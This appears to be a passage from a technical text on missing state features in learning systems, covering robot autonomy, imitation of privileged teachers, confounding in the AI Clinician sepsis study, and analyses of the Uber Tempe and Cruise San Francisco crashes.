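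Suppose the robot's description of a door includes only that it is closed. The person lets the robot open light doors but not heavy ones, so the same description sometimes leads to approval and sometimes to refusal. The person is consistent, but the answers look random to the robot. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) notes that such a robot still settles on a level of autonomy, though it may be a low one.

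To limit the number of states, the robot's planner leaves out some features that are available from its sensors or outside sources. When the software can't predict the response to an action reliably enough, it searches these unused features for one that distinguishes between the responses.

For example, suppose the robot has asked to open closed doors 40 times and received 20 approvals and 20 refusals. These invented counts show how three unused features would divide the answers:

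| Unused feature | Approved / refused | Approved / refused | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door size | Light: 19 / 1 | Heavy: 1 / 19 | 0.9 |
| Door colour | White: 14 / 6 | Blue: 6 / 14 | 0.4 |
| Time of day | Morning: 11 / 9 | Afternoon: 9 / 11 | 0.1 |

If the four counts in a row are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the correlation is

$$\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

For door size this is $(361-1)/400=0.9$, so the software tries door size first. It retrains its predictor with the new feature on 75% of the data and tests it on the rest, since a feature can fit a small sample by luck. If the predictions improve enough, the planner starts using door size. The description "closed door" is then split into two, and the robot can predict the answer correctly 95% of the time for each.

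If every light door the robot had seen was white and every heavy one blue, colour would score as highly as size, and the robot could not tell from the data which one mattered. Basich and colleagues built this correlation into one building of a simulated campus where a robot delivered packages. The simulated person responded at random 5% of the time. When the robot travelled between randomly chosen rooms, it added only features that the simulated person used. When it repeated a single route, it crossed only one crosswalk, so its data didn't vary enough for it to find the missing crosswalk feature.

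In *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, a later version of the work, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues ran 200 deliveries on random routes. The robot found all four missing features: door size, how the door opens, visibility at crosswalks and the time of day. The time of day served as a substitute for pedestrian traffic, which the simulated person cared about but the robot couldn't sense. By the end, the robot used the right level of autonomy in nearly 100% of states. A robot that couldn't add features stayed at about 93%, which is high only because most places on the campus have no door or crosswalk.

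The method was also tested on a small physical robot that could open push doors but not pull doors. At first the robot took the shortest route and needed a person to open a pull door. After it added door type to its state description, it went through a push door but then tried another pull door, because it did not yet have enough evidence that door type explained the refusals. It eventually took a longer route with only push doors. This was a single demonstration on one small course, so it shows that the method can run on real hardware but not how reliable it is.

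### Predicting a person is not the same as preventing harm

In *Competence-Aware Systems* (2022), Basich, Svegliato and colleagues applied the method to a simulated self-driving car that had to use the oncoming lane to overtake an obstacle. Three simulated passengers took control for different reasons, such as bad weather or a vehicle waiting behind. Without the extra features, the car learned to hand over control in many situations it could have handled itself. With the features, it chose the right level of autonomy in all or nearly all the situations it visited, after fewer than 50 responses from each passenger.

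The method finds features that explain a person's reactions, and these are the features that matter for safety only if the person is reacting to danger. In one of the paper's examples, a car is right to wait for oncoming traffic, but a passenger who feels pressure from the driver behind may take over. The software would add the vehicle behind as a feature because it predicts what the passenger will do, even though that vehicle doesn't make waiting any less safe. And if nobody notices or minds the dirty rug, the feedback contains no conflict to prompt the software to search for a missing feature.

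Basich and colleagues proved that the robot will eventually be able to predict the person's responses in every state, but only if it can access every feature the person uses, the person is reasonably consistent, and every situation keeps recurring. If the missing feature is black ice and no sensor responds to it, the search can't find it. The person can still forbid the robot to act alone, so the robot may remain safe without learning the reason.

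Several newer methods also choose among features the robot already has. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model marks which parts of the state matter for an instruction. *Robots That Know What to Ask* treats features that vary widely between demonstrations as ones the teacher covered poorly. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same variation to decide what to ask about the person's preferences, but it still assumes a list of candidate features.

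### Teaching a robot a new feature

A person can also teach the robot a feature that isn't on its list. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a laptop until someone pushes it away. If the software estimates that its known features explain the push poorly, the robot asks for *feature traces*. To give one, the person moves the arm to a place where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, and then steadily away until the distance seems safe.

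A neural network learns the new feature $\phi$ from the order of the positions along each trace. For any two positions $s$ and $s'$, it models the probability that $s$ has more of the feature as

$$P(s>s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}.$$

The traces had 39 positions on average, and a trace of that length gives $39\times38/2=741$ comparisons, so a few traces provide a lot of data. The software then uses the original push to work out how much the new feature should matter.

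In three tasks with a real robot arm, this method produced a more accurate reward than learning from full demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones. However, all twelve had a technical background, and the researchers had told them which features to teach. A later version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also lets people teach features one at a time before the robot learns the task.

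The robot must be able to calculate the new feature from its raw input, even if no one has named or listed that feature. Here the input included the laptop's position. Without that information, the robot couldn't have learned to avoid the laptop, however many traces it received.

Language can be a quicker way to add missing features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that edits a robot's features when a person says something like "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model first checks whether the existing features cover the instruction. If they don't, it proposes a new one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes the code to calculate it. It may then broaden the feature, for example to all electronic devices, and it removes features that seem irrelevant. The robot learns from demonstrations how much weight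 to give each remaining feature.

The researchers tested FLEX on simple navigation tasks, scored from 0 (worst behaviour) to 1 (best). When the robot needed only a new feature, FLEX and a method that can only add features both scored 1.00, while a language model that rewrote the whole feature set in one step scored 0.64. When the features needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 and the other methods scored between 0.69 and 0.83. In a simulated robot-arm task, FLEX kept scoring high over sequences of five corrections, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated.

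Twelve people then typed corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method on performance, understanding their intent, and avoiding unintended consequences. As in the study by Bobu and colleagues, the researchers decided in advance what the robot should learn and showed participants the correct movement next to the robot's. Neither study tested whether people would notice a missing feature without being told what to look for.

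FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. Removing features is also risky, because a feature that seems irrelevant to one complaint may matter for a hazard nobody has mentioned yet. The code for a new feature can only use information the robot has, so "Don't push that over the rug" would help the box-pushing robot only if its vision system could already detect rugs.

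## Learning from a teacher who sees more than the learner

Engineers often train a robot to copy a *teacher*, a program that has already learned the task with more information than the robot will have. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing et al., 2024) gives the example of a driving teacher that receives the layout of its surroundings and the position of everyone in traffic, while the *student* that copies it receives only camera images. A simulator can easily supply this extra, or *privileged*, information, and the teacher learns fast because it doesn't have to interpret images. Copying the teacher then usually takes the student far less practice than trial and error.

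Learning from a teacher becomes difficult when the teacher's choices depend on information the student lacks. Two states can look identical to the student while the teacher acts differently in them, so the student receives contradictory examples for the same description.

### What copying produces

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what the student learns from such examples. Let $\pi_T(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the teacher takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the student minimises cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly its probabilities predict the teacher's actions, then its best policy for a description $u$ is

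$$\pi_S(a\mid u)=\sum_{s\in H_u}P(s\mid u)\,\pi_T(a\mid s).$$

The student learns the teacher's average behaviour over all the states in the cell. Weihs and colleagues use the term *imitation gap* for the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's.

The average of a teacher's actions can be unsafe in every state. Suppose a barrier blocks the middle of a road and one side, and only the teacher knows which side is open. The teacher always steers to the open side, which is left half the time and right half the time. A student that minimises cross-entropy learns to steer left or right with equal probability, so it hits the barrier half the time. If steering is represented as a number and the student minimises squared error, it learns the mean of left and right, so it drives straight ahead, which the teacher never did, and hits the barrier every time. Braking would have been safe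 in both states, but the teacher had no reason to brake, so the student has no example of it.

More examples only make the student's estimate of the teacher's average action more precise. DAgger, a standard method, has the teacher label the states the student reaches, which helps when demonstrations miss dangerous states. But the teacher's labels still depend on information the student lacks, so situations that look the same to the student can get conflicting labels.

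### The poisoned doors

Weihs and colleagues illustrated the problem with $N$ doors. The first has a combination lock whose code is the same in every round. Opening it earns a reward of 1, and a wrong code earns nothing. The other doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each round, hides a reward of 2, and opening any of the rest gives a reward of −2.

The teacher knows where the prize is and always earns 2. It never uses the locked door, so the student never learns to use it either. The student picks among the other $N-1$ doors at random and earns on average

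$$\frac{2+(N-2)(-2)}{N-1}=-\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1}.$$

| Number of doors | Teacher | Locked door, with the code | Copying the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −0.67 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | −1.56 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | −1.96 |

With four doors, the student earns 2.67 less than the teacher. Aliasing regret accounts for only 1 of that, because an agent that doesn't know where the prize is can still earn 1 from the locked door. The other 1.67 comes from copying the teacher. The learner in the ambulance example found the best policy its description allowed, but the student here does worse than the best policy available to it because its training rewards it for matching the teacher, not for earning points.

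A common remedy is to copy the teacher first and then continue with reinforcement learning. In this problem, that is worse than never copying, because the student has to unlearn its habit of opening the other doors and then find the code by luck. The experiments had $3^{10}$ (59,049) possible codes.

### Relying less on the teacher

The remedy proposed by Weihs and colleagues, called ADVISOR, has the student copy the teacher only where it can reproduce the teacher's choices. They added a second output to the student's network, which does nothing but imitate. At each state, they measured the distance $d(s)$ between the teacher's action probabilities and those of this imitator (again a Kullback–Leibler divergence), and set a weight

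$$w(s)=e^{-\alpha d(s)}.$$

The student's training loss is $w$ times the imitation loss plus $1-w$ times an ordinary reinforcement learning loss.

With four doors, the imitator gives each unlocked door a probability of one third, while the teacher is certain of one, so the distance is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. With $\alpha=4$, the smallest value tested, the weight on imitation is $3^{-4}$, or about 1%, and the student chooses its door almost entirely by reward. The code never changes, so if the teacher enters it at the locked door, the student can copy the digits exactly. The weight for those actions is close to 1.

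These are the scores for the best method of each type. In the second task, the agent must cross a dark maze of lava and can turn on the light with a switch.

| Training | Poisoned doors | Dark lava maze |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation only | −0.59 | 0 |
| Both, in sequence or in a fixed mixture | −0.17 | 0 |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.8 |

The imitation score for the doors is close to the predicted −0.67. Copying has a different weakness in the lava maze, because a teacher that already has the information never demonstrates how to get it. This teacher knows the whole map and walks the shortest path whether or not the light is on, so it never touches the switch.

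Even a student with perfect memory can fail for this reason. Suppose it starts in the middle of a corridor, ten squares from either end, and can see only one square each way. The goal is at one end. The sensible policy is to pick a direction and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The teacher can see the goal and goes straight to it, left in half the runs and right in the other half. A student that copies the teacher therefore steps left or right at random until it sees an end, and needs about 91 steps on average. In experiments on a two-dimensional version, students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher could see only as far as they could, and much worse when it could see even slightly further.

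ADVISOR's advantage was smaller on standard tasks. In realistic simulated homes, it reached a target point in 88% of runs, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. When the task was to find a named object, it succeeded in 30% of runs, compared with 32% for reinforcement learning alone. Weihs and colleagues mostly tested navigation, where a program can easily calculate the teacher's shortest path. The method also relies on trial and error where the student can't follow the teacher, which is harmless in a simulator, but on a real road the student would have to hit some barriers to learn to brake.

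### Changing the teacher instead

Messikommer and colleagues trained the teacher and the student together and penalised the teacher for actions the student could not predict. In one of their mazes, the student couldn't tell lava from a safe path. An ordinary teacher took a shortcut through the maze that the student couldn't copy safely, while the penalised teacher walked around it, so the student could follow. In a flying task, the teacher learned to point the drone's camera forwards so the student could see obstacles, although the teacher didn't need the camera.

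A penalty has to compete with the task reward, so the teacher may still use some privileged information. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, removed the information itself. Their software learns a shared representation from pairs of teacher and student observations of the same state. It keeps what can be recovered from both and discards the rest, and the teacher then learns the task from this representation alone. (*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the same idea.) These are the students' success rates:

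| Task | Plain copying | Penalised teacher | RAIL | Reinforcement learning by the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right corner of a grid, which only the teacher knows | 24% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Cross a field of obstacles, with a view only straight ahead | 12% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Collect objects in a 3D room | 28% | 49% | 98% | 78% |

Mammadov and colleagues also checked whether missing information caused the other methods to fail. When they gave the students the same information as the teacher, every method matched or came close to the teacher's performance. This is strong evidence, of the same kind as Heng's restored log entry. They then used a separate network to test whether the target corner could be read from the teacher's representation. The network identified the corner correctly 25.4% of the time, where chance is 25%, although it could read the agent's own position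 perfectly.

The success rates don't measure the extra time a teacher spends searching when it doesn't know the right corner, because a run counts as a success if the agent arrives within 60 steps. The method also can't recover anything the student is missing. If the student has no feature for ambulances, the teacher loses its ambulance feature too. All the experiments took place in simulation.

Copying a privileged teacher works in many tasks, and *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) examines when. In its experiments, students controlled simulated walking bodies and saw only the last three images. If a body moves predictably, recent images nearly determine its state, so copying should in theory compete with reinforcement learning. Random movement can leave several states possible, which causes errors that no amount of training removes. Copying became less competitive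 as the researchers added noise to the motors. Training the teacher with extra noise sometimes made it better to copy, probably because its actions then differed less between similar states.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises that a student in this position needs either a response that is robust to the uncertainty or additional sensors. The teacher can also pass on some of its knowledge in advance. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) does this for a robot that retrieves objects from a pile. Before the robot moves, software with full information about the scene makes a plan, and the robot keeps that plan as an extra input when it can no longer see everything.

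Language models can have the same problem. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the teacher has a reference solution in its input and the student does not. When they continued from partial answers that had gone wrong, the teacher of a small model reached the correct answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. The paper proves that the student can at best match the teacher's average over the possible reference solutions. It also predicts that copying the teacher where its advantage is large can make the student less certain.

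### The AI Clinician

Doctors can also see things that a program learning from their records can't. The best-known case is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* in October 2018. Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about how much of each to give.

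The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one teaching hospital in Boston. Its designers extracted 48 variables for each patient, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and earlier treatment, and summarised them in four-hour steps over up to 72 hours. They sorted these summaries into 750 clusters and treated each cluster as one state. The 25 possible actions combined five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise.

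The program estimated from the records which treatment in each cluster led to the best survival, rather than copying the doctors, and it could only recommend treatments that doctors had used reasonably often. The designers then tested it on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, using survival to the end of the hospital stay as the outcome. On the reward scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and the program's at 84.5. The program recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors had used them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the program would have recommended.

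### How a helpful drug can look harmful

The designers acknowledged that the data only partly captured a patient's condition. A doctor may notice that a patient is confused or getting worse quickly, but this may never enter the records. Other details are recorded but lost when software averages four hours of readings or puts different patients in one cluster.

A lost detail distorts the estimates if it influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's chance of survival. Statisticians call this *hidden confounding*. In this invented example, a cluster contains 100 sicker patients and 100 less sick ones. The doctors can tell them apart, but the program can't. The drug saves lives in both groups, and the doctors give it mostly to the sicker patients.

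| | Received the drug | Died | Did not receive it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| More ill | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Whole cluster | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

The program has only one row, in which the drug appears to raise mortality from 18% to 33%. It would therefore never recommend the drug and would predict that 18% of patients would die. Actually, 30% would die, compared with 25.5% if the doctors decided who received the drug and 22.5% if everyone received it.

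The error can also go the other way and make a harmful treatment look effective. Suppose a treatment adds 5 percentage points to mortality in both groups, and doctors give it to 80 of the less ill patients and 20 of the more ill. If mortality without it is again 10% for the less ill and 50% for the more ill, then 23% of treated patients die, compared with 42% of untreated patients.

In both examples one choice is best for everyone in the cluster, but the learner still gets the wrong answer, as it does in the chain of eight states. The mistake comes from how the doctors chose whom to treat, so more records gathered in the same way would not help. If the doctors had decided by tossing a coin, treated and untreated patients would have been equally ill on average, and the mistake would disappear.

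Komorowski and colleagues removed one confounder of this kind. When doctors judge that a patient can't be saved, they may stop the vasopressors, and the patient then dies. A program trained without the doctors' reason for stopping would wrongly learn that stopping caused the death, so the researchers excluded patients whose records fitted this pattern.

A simulation shows that the usual tests can miss this problem. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes how Oberst and Sontag trained a policy in a sepsis simulator while hiding the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. Methods that estimate a policy's value from existing records rated the policy too highly, and it performed poorly when they ran it in the simulator. The simulator was much simpler than a hospital, and limited data also contributed to the errors.

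### The dispute over the evidence

Before the AI Clinician was published, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who helped build it, co-wrote *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which warned that reinforcement learning is not immune to confounding. Palmer (2019) applied this point to the program's main recommendation in the journal *Critical Care*, arguing that it is hard to tell whether giving less fluid improves survival or is merely associated with it.

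Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the method more directly in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), they suggested that the method may recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients, because the usual treatments have consistently poor results, while a rare treatment can have a high estimated value based on very few cases. They also found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' real treatment. They objected that the program would give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

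The designers answered in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They explained that the no-drug policy scores well because the evaluation can use only patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. They argued that their program could not be benefiting from the same bias because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. On rare treatments, they reported that in 513 of the 750 clusters, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. They also pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, so the results were weak evidence about the original system.

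The last point is fair, but the reply doesn't rule out confounding. The no-drug score came from healthy patients, which shows that good health can be mistaken for good treatment in the evaluation. A program that recommends more of one drug avoids the most obvious form of this error, but it could still be wrong about which patients in a cluster benefit. In the other 237 clusters, at most 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.

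The designers also checked their model by simulating patients under the doctors' policy. In the simulation 22.47% of patients died, almost exactly the real figure of 22.5%. This check can't detect hidden confounding. In the invented cluster above, a model given only the bottom row also predicts the doctors' mortality perfectly, at 25.5%, and is wrong only about what would happen if they changed their treatment.

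The lower mortality of patients whose doses matched the recommendations is also weak evidence, because patients who are easier to treat may be more likely to receive standard doses. According to the reply, the comparison also used each patient's average dose, so someone who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

No evidence shows that hidden confounding in the AI Clinician harmed a patient. Its designers had tested it only on past records, and wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed prospective testing. The case shows that the evidence for a treatment policy can be unreliable, but not that this policy was worse than the doctors'.

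Later researchers have studied how doctors respond to such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to measure how the AI Clinician's suggestions changed prescriptions, and *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examined when clinicians accept recommendations based on the AI Clinician. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues continued this research with *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, released in October 2026. Doctors' responses matter for safety because a doctor who can see what the records leave out may be able to reject a bad recommendation. But a scenario based on an old record can't show whether following the advice would have saved the patient.

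Newer systems increasingly try to address the causal problem directly. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, covers reinforcement learning for fluid decisions alongside causal machine learning and methods that estimate what would have happened under a different treatment. Such methods can correct for differences between patients that are recorded in the data, but they need further assumptions or a randomized trial to correct for a difference that only the doctor noticed.

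## Two self-driving cars that misrepresented a pedestrian

Two crashes involving self-driving cars are much better documented than the treatment decisions behind the AI Clinician. One car killed a woman who was crossing the road, and the other dragged an injured woman about 20 feet. Both cars logged what their sensors registered and how their software interpreted it, so investigators could compare the interpretation with the sensor data.

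### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

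| Seconds before impact | Herzberg's class in the software | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Drove on |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Drove on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Drove on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above | Drove on |
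| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Drove on |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The car slowed from about 45 mph to 40.5 mph over this period, but only because it was approaching a right turn on its route.

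The car reported no sensor failure. Its radar detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, and the system kept detecting her until the crash. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it predicted a collision only when she was already in the car's lane.

### How the software lost her movement

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says the software predicted an object's path from its *goal*, which depended on its class, and its *tracking history*, the record of where it had been. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object in the class "other" had no goal. The software treated it as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

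This process left out the possibility that someone might cross the road away from a crosswalk, because the software assigned no goal to a pedestrian there either. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's measured velocity, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It also stopped using an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed.

A single position doesn't show how something is moving, just as one frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is going. Suppose a person is 20 feet to the left of the car's path and walks towards it at 4.5 feet per second. The software can work out from two positions a second apart that the person will reach the car's path in about four seconds, but with only one position it can't distinguish the person from a bicycle parked on the same spot. This is an action conflict, because the car should brake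 for the person and drive past the bicycle.

Memory is the standard remedy for this kind of aliasing. Uber's software stored the object's past positions but discarded them whenever it reclassified the object. Reclassification meant the software was unsure what the object was, but it gave no reason to doubt where the lidar had located it a moment earlier.

Neither omission fully explains the error on its own. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had some tracking history again but still predicted that Herzberg would travel along the next lane, because it assumed that goal for vehicles and bicycles. That history covered only a few tenths of a second, too little to show much sideways movement. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, her class stayed the same, but that class was "other", which the software always treated as stationary.

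Unlike the ambulances missing from the simulator, people crossing away from crosswalks were familiar to Uber, but the company had not given its software a way to anticipate them. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber also trained its operators for them on a closed course with motorised dummies.

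### Would a better prediction have prevented the crash?

Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. According to the company, the new version would have classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and started braking early enough to avoid her.

This is weaker evidence about the cause than Heng's experiment, whose only change was to restore one missing sentence. Uber had changed how the software combined sensor data, made it keep an object's tracking history when the object's class changed, allowed for crossings away from crosswalks, and altered the braking rules. The simulation shows that these changes together were enough, but not which of them mattered. Because the new software classified Herzberg correctly, the repair to the tracking history may not have affected the result. A rerun with the original sequence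 of classes and an unbroken history would have been a better test of whether the lost history was the cause.

The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 140 feet to stop within those limits, so it would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before the impact. At 2.5 seconds, the software still predicted that Herzberg would move along the next lane. If it had predicted her path correctly then and braked at once, the car could have stopped in time without emergency braking.

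### The other causes

When the software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time within its braking limits. Uber had designed the software to suppress braking for one second in such emergencies because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her. If the permitted braking could not prevent the crash after that, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually rather than brake as hard as it could to reduce the force of the impact.

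Police tests found that the Volvo could brake much harder than Uber's software allowed. At the measured rate, the car needed about 68 feet to stop from 43 mph. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the suppression began, so full braking at that moment might just have avoided the crash. If full braking had started 0.3 seconds later, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 20 mph instead of 39.

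Volvo's own emergency braking system was off because Uber's setup disabled it whenever the self-driving software was in control. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

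The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

The operator was in effect the car's oracle, because she could see what its description left out. But the car could request help only if something in that description indicated danger, and it alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB also pointed out that people are bad at watching for failures in a system that rarely fails. Uber had made this worse by replacing its two-person crews with single operators in late 2017 and rarely reviewing video of them at work. It had no safety division or formal safety plan.

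The board listed several contributing causes, including Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It treated the software's errors mainly as a risk that Uber had failed to manage, since anyone who tests an unfinished system on public roads should expect it to misclassify objects.

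That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but the incomplete representation still mattered, as one of several failures that had to coincide. Even with the other failures, a correct prediction, full braking or an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

### The San Francisco crash

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise crossed Market Street in San Francisco next to a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the road ahead of them against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph. The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath.

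Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and released a redacted version of Exponent's analysis (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found that the first impact may have been unavoidable. The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, which was also the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. The car sent its first braking command about half a second later. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too.

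The self-driving car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan accurately until they collided, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. However, its planning software did not account for the possible results of a collision, such as the woman ending up in the self-driving car's lane. Exponent counted this as a contributing factor.

### One response for two situations

The car's more serious mistake was to start moving again. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), a notice to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes how the software chose whether to pull over out of traffic or stay put after a collision. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

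Each response suits a different state of the world. A car that has had a minor collision and then blocks a traffic lane could cause another one, so it should pull over. A car with a person underneath should not move. These invented losses show how unequal the two mistakes are:

| | Pull over | Stay put |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody under the car | 0 | 1 |
| Somebody under the car | 1,000 | 0 |

By the same calculation as for the ambulance, a car with these losses that has hit a person should stay put if the probability that somebody is under it is more than $1/1001$, or about 0.1%.

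The Cruise software acted on a single, incorrect estimate of the woman's position. It used the latest tracking data to work out where an impact had happened. Just before the collision, the woman was lying so low and so close to the car that the lidar sensors used by the software could detect only her raised leg, which was bent outwards towards the next lane. The software wrongly located her beside the car and treated the impact as a side collision, so it chose to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

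The description "side impact with a person" covered both someone who had been knocked clear of the car and someone who was trapped beneath it. The software had a separate category for front impacts, which partly provided the distinction it needed. But it put this collision in the wrong category, and afterwards it had no track of the woman with which to correct the mistake.

The software had stopped classifying the woman reliably after the Nissan hit her, but Exponent found that this did not affect the decision to pull over. After a collision, the software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable person, so it responded to an unidentified object as it would to a pedestrian. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map made the software reject that position and drive on. With a correct map, mistaking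 the collision for a side impact might have done no further harm.

### What the car's sensors recorded

Other sensors continued to provide evidence of the woman's position:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the woman and triggers the anti-lock brakes |
| 1.8 | The car stops briefly and moves off again |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's movement |
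| 5.8 | The left rear wheel's rotation no longer matches the others, and the software begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

A camera on the car's left side had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them.

Stopping was the right decision, but the car finally stopped because the mismatch between its wheels had put it into what Cruise called a degraded state, a category for malfunctions. Nothing in Exponent's account suggests that the software ever identified a person under the car.

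These signals were ambiguous on their own. A wheel can slip on a wet road, and a pair of legs at the edge of a wide-angle image is hard to interpret. But a slipping wheel is much stronger evidence of a person under the car a few seconds after a collision with a pedestrian than it is on an ordinary trip. To use the signals this way, the software would have had to combine them with its record of the collision.

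Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have been aware of an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Such a driver couldn't have seen under the car either, but would have known that the person's position was uncertain and that it was important to find out where they were.

Cruise told NHTSA that the car would have remained stationary with an update to its collision detection software. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, repeated this statement without reporting a test of its own. By then, Cruise had stopped operating. As in Uber's case, the main evidence that the update would have worked comes from the company that made it.

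Ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a million-mile test would have a 1% to 10% chance of including one.

### Sensed but not represented

These are the main differences between the two cases:

| | Tempe | San Francisco |
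|---|---|---|
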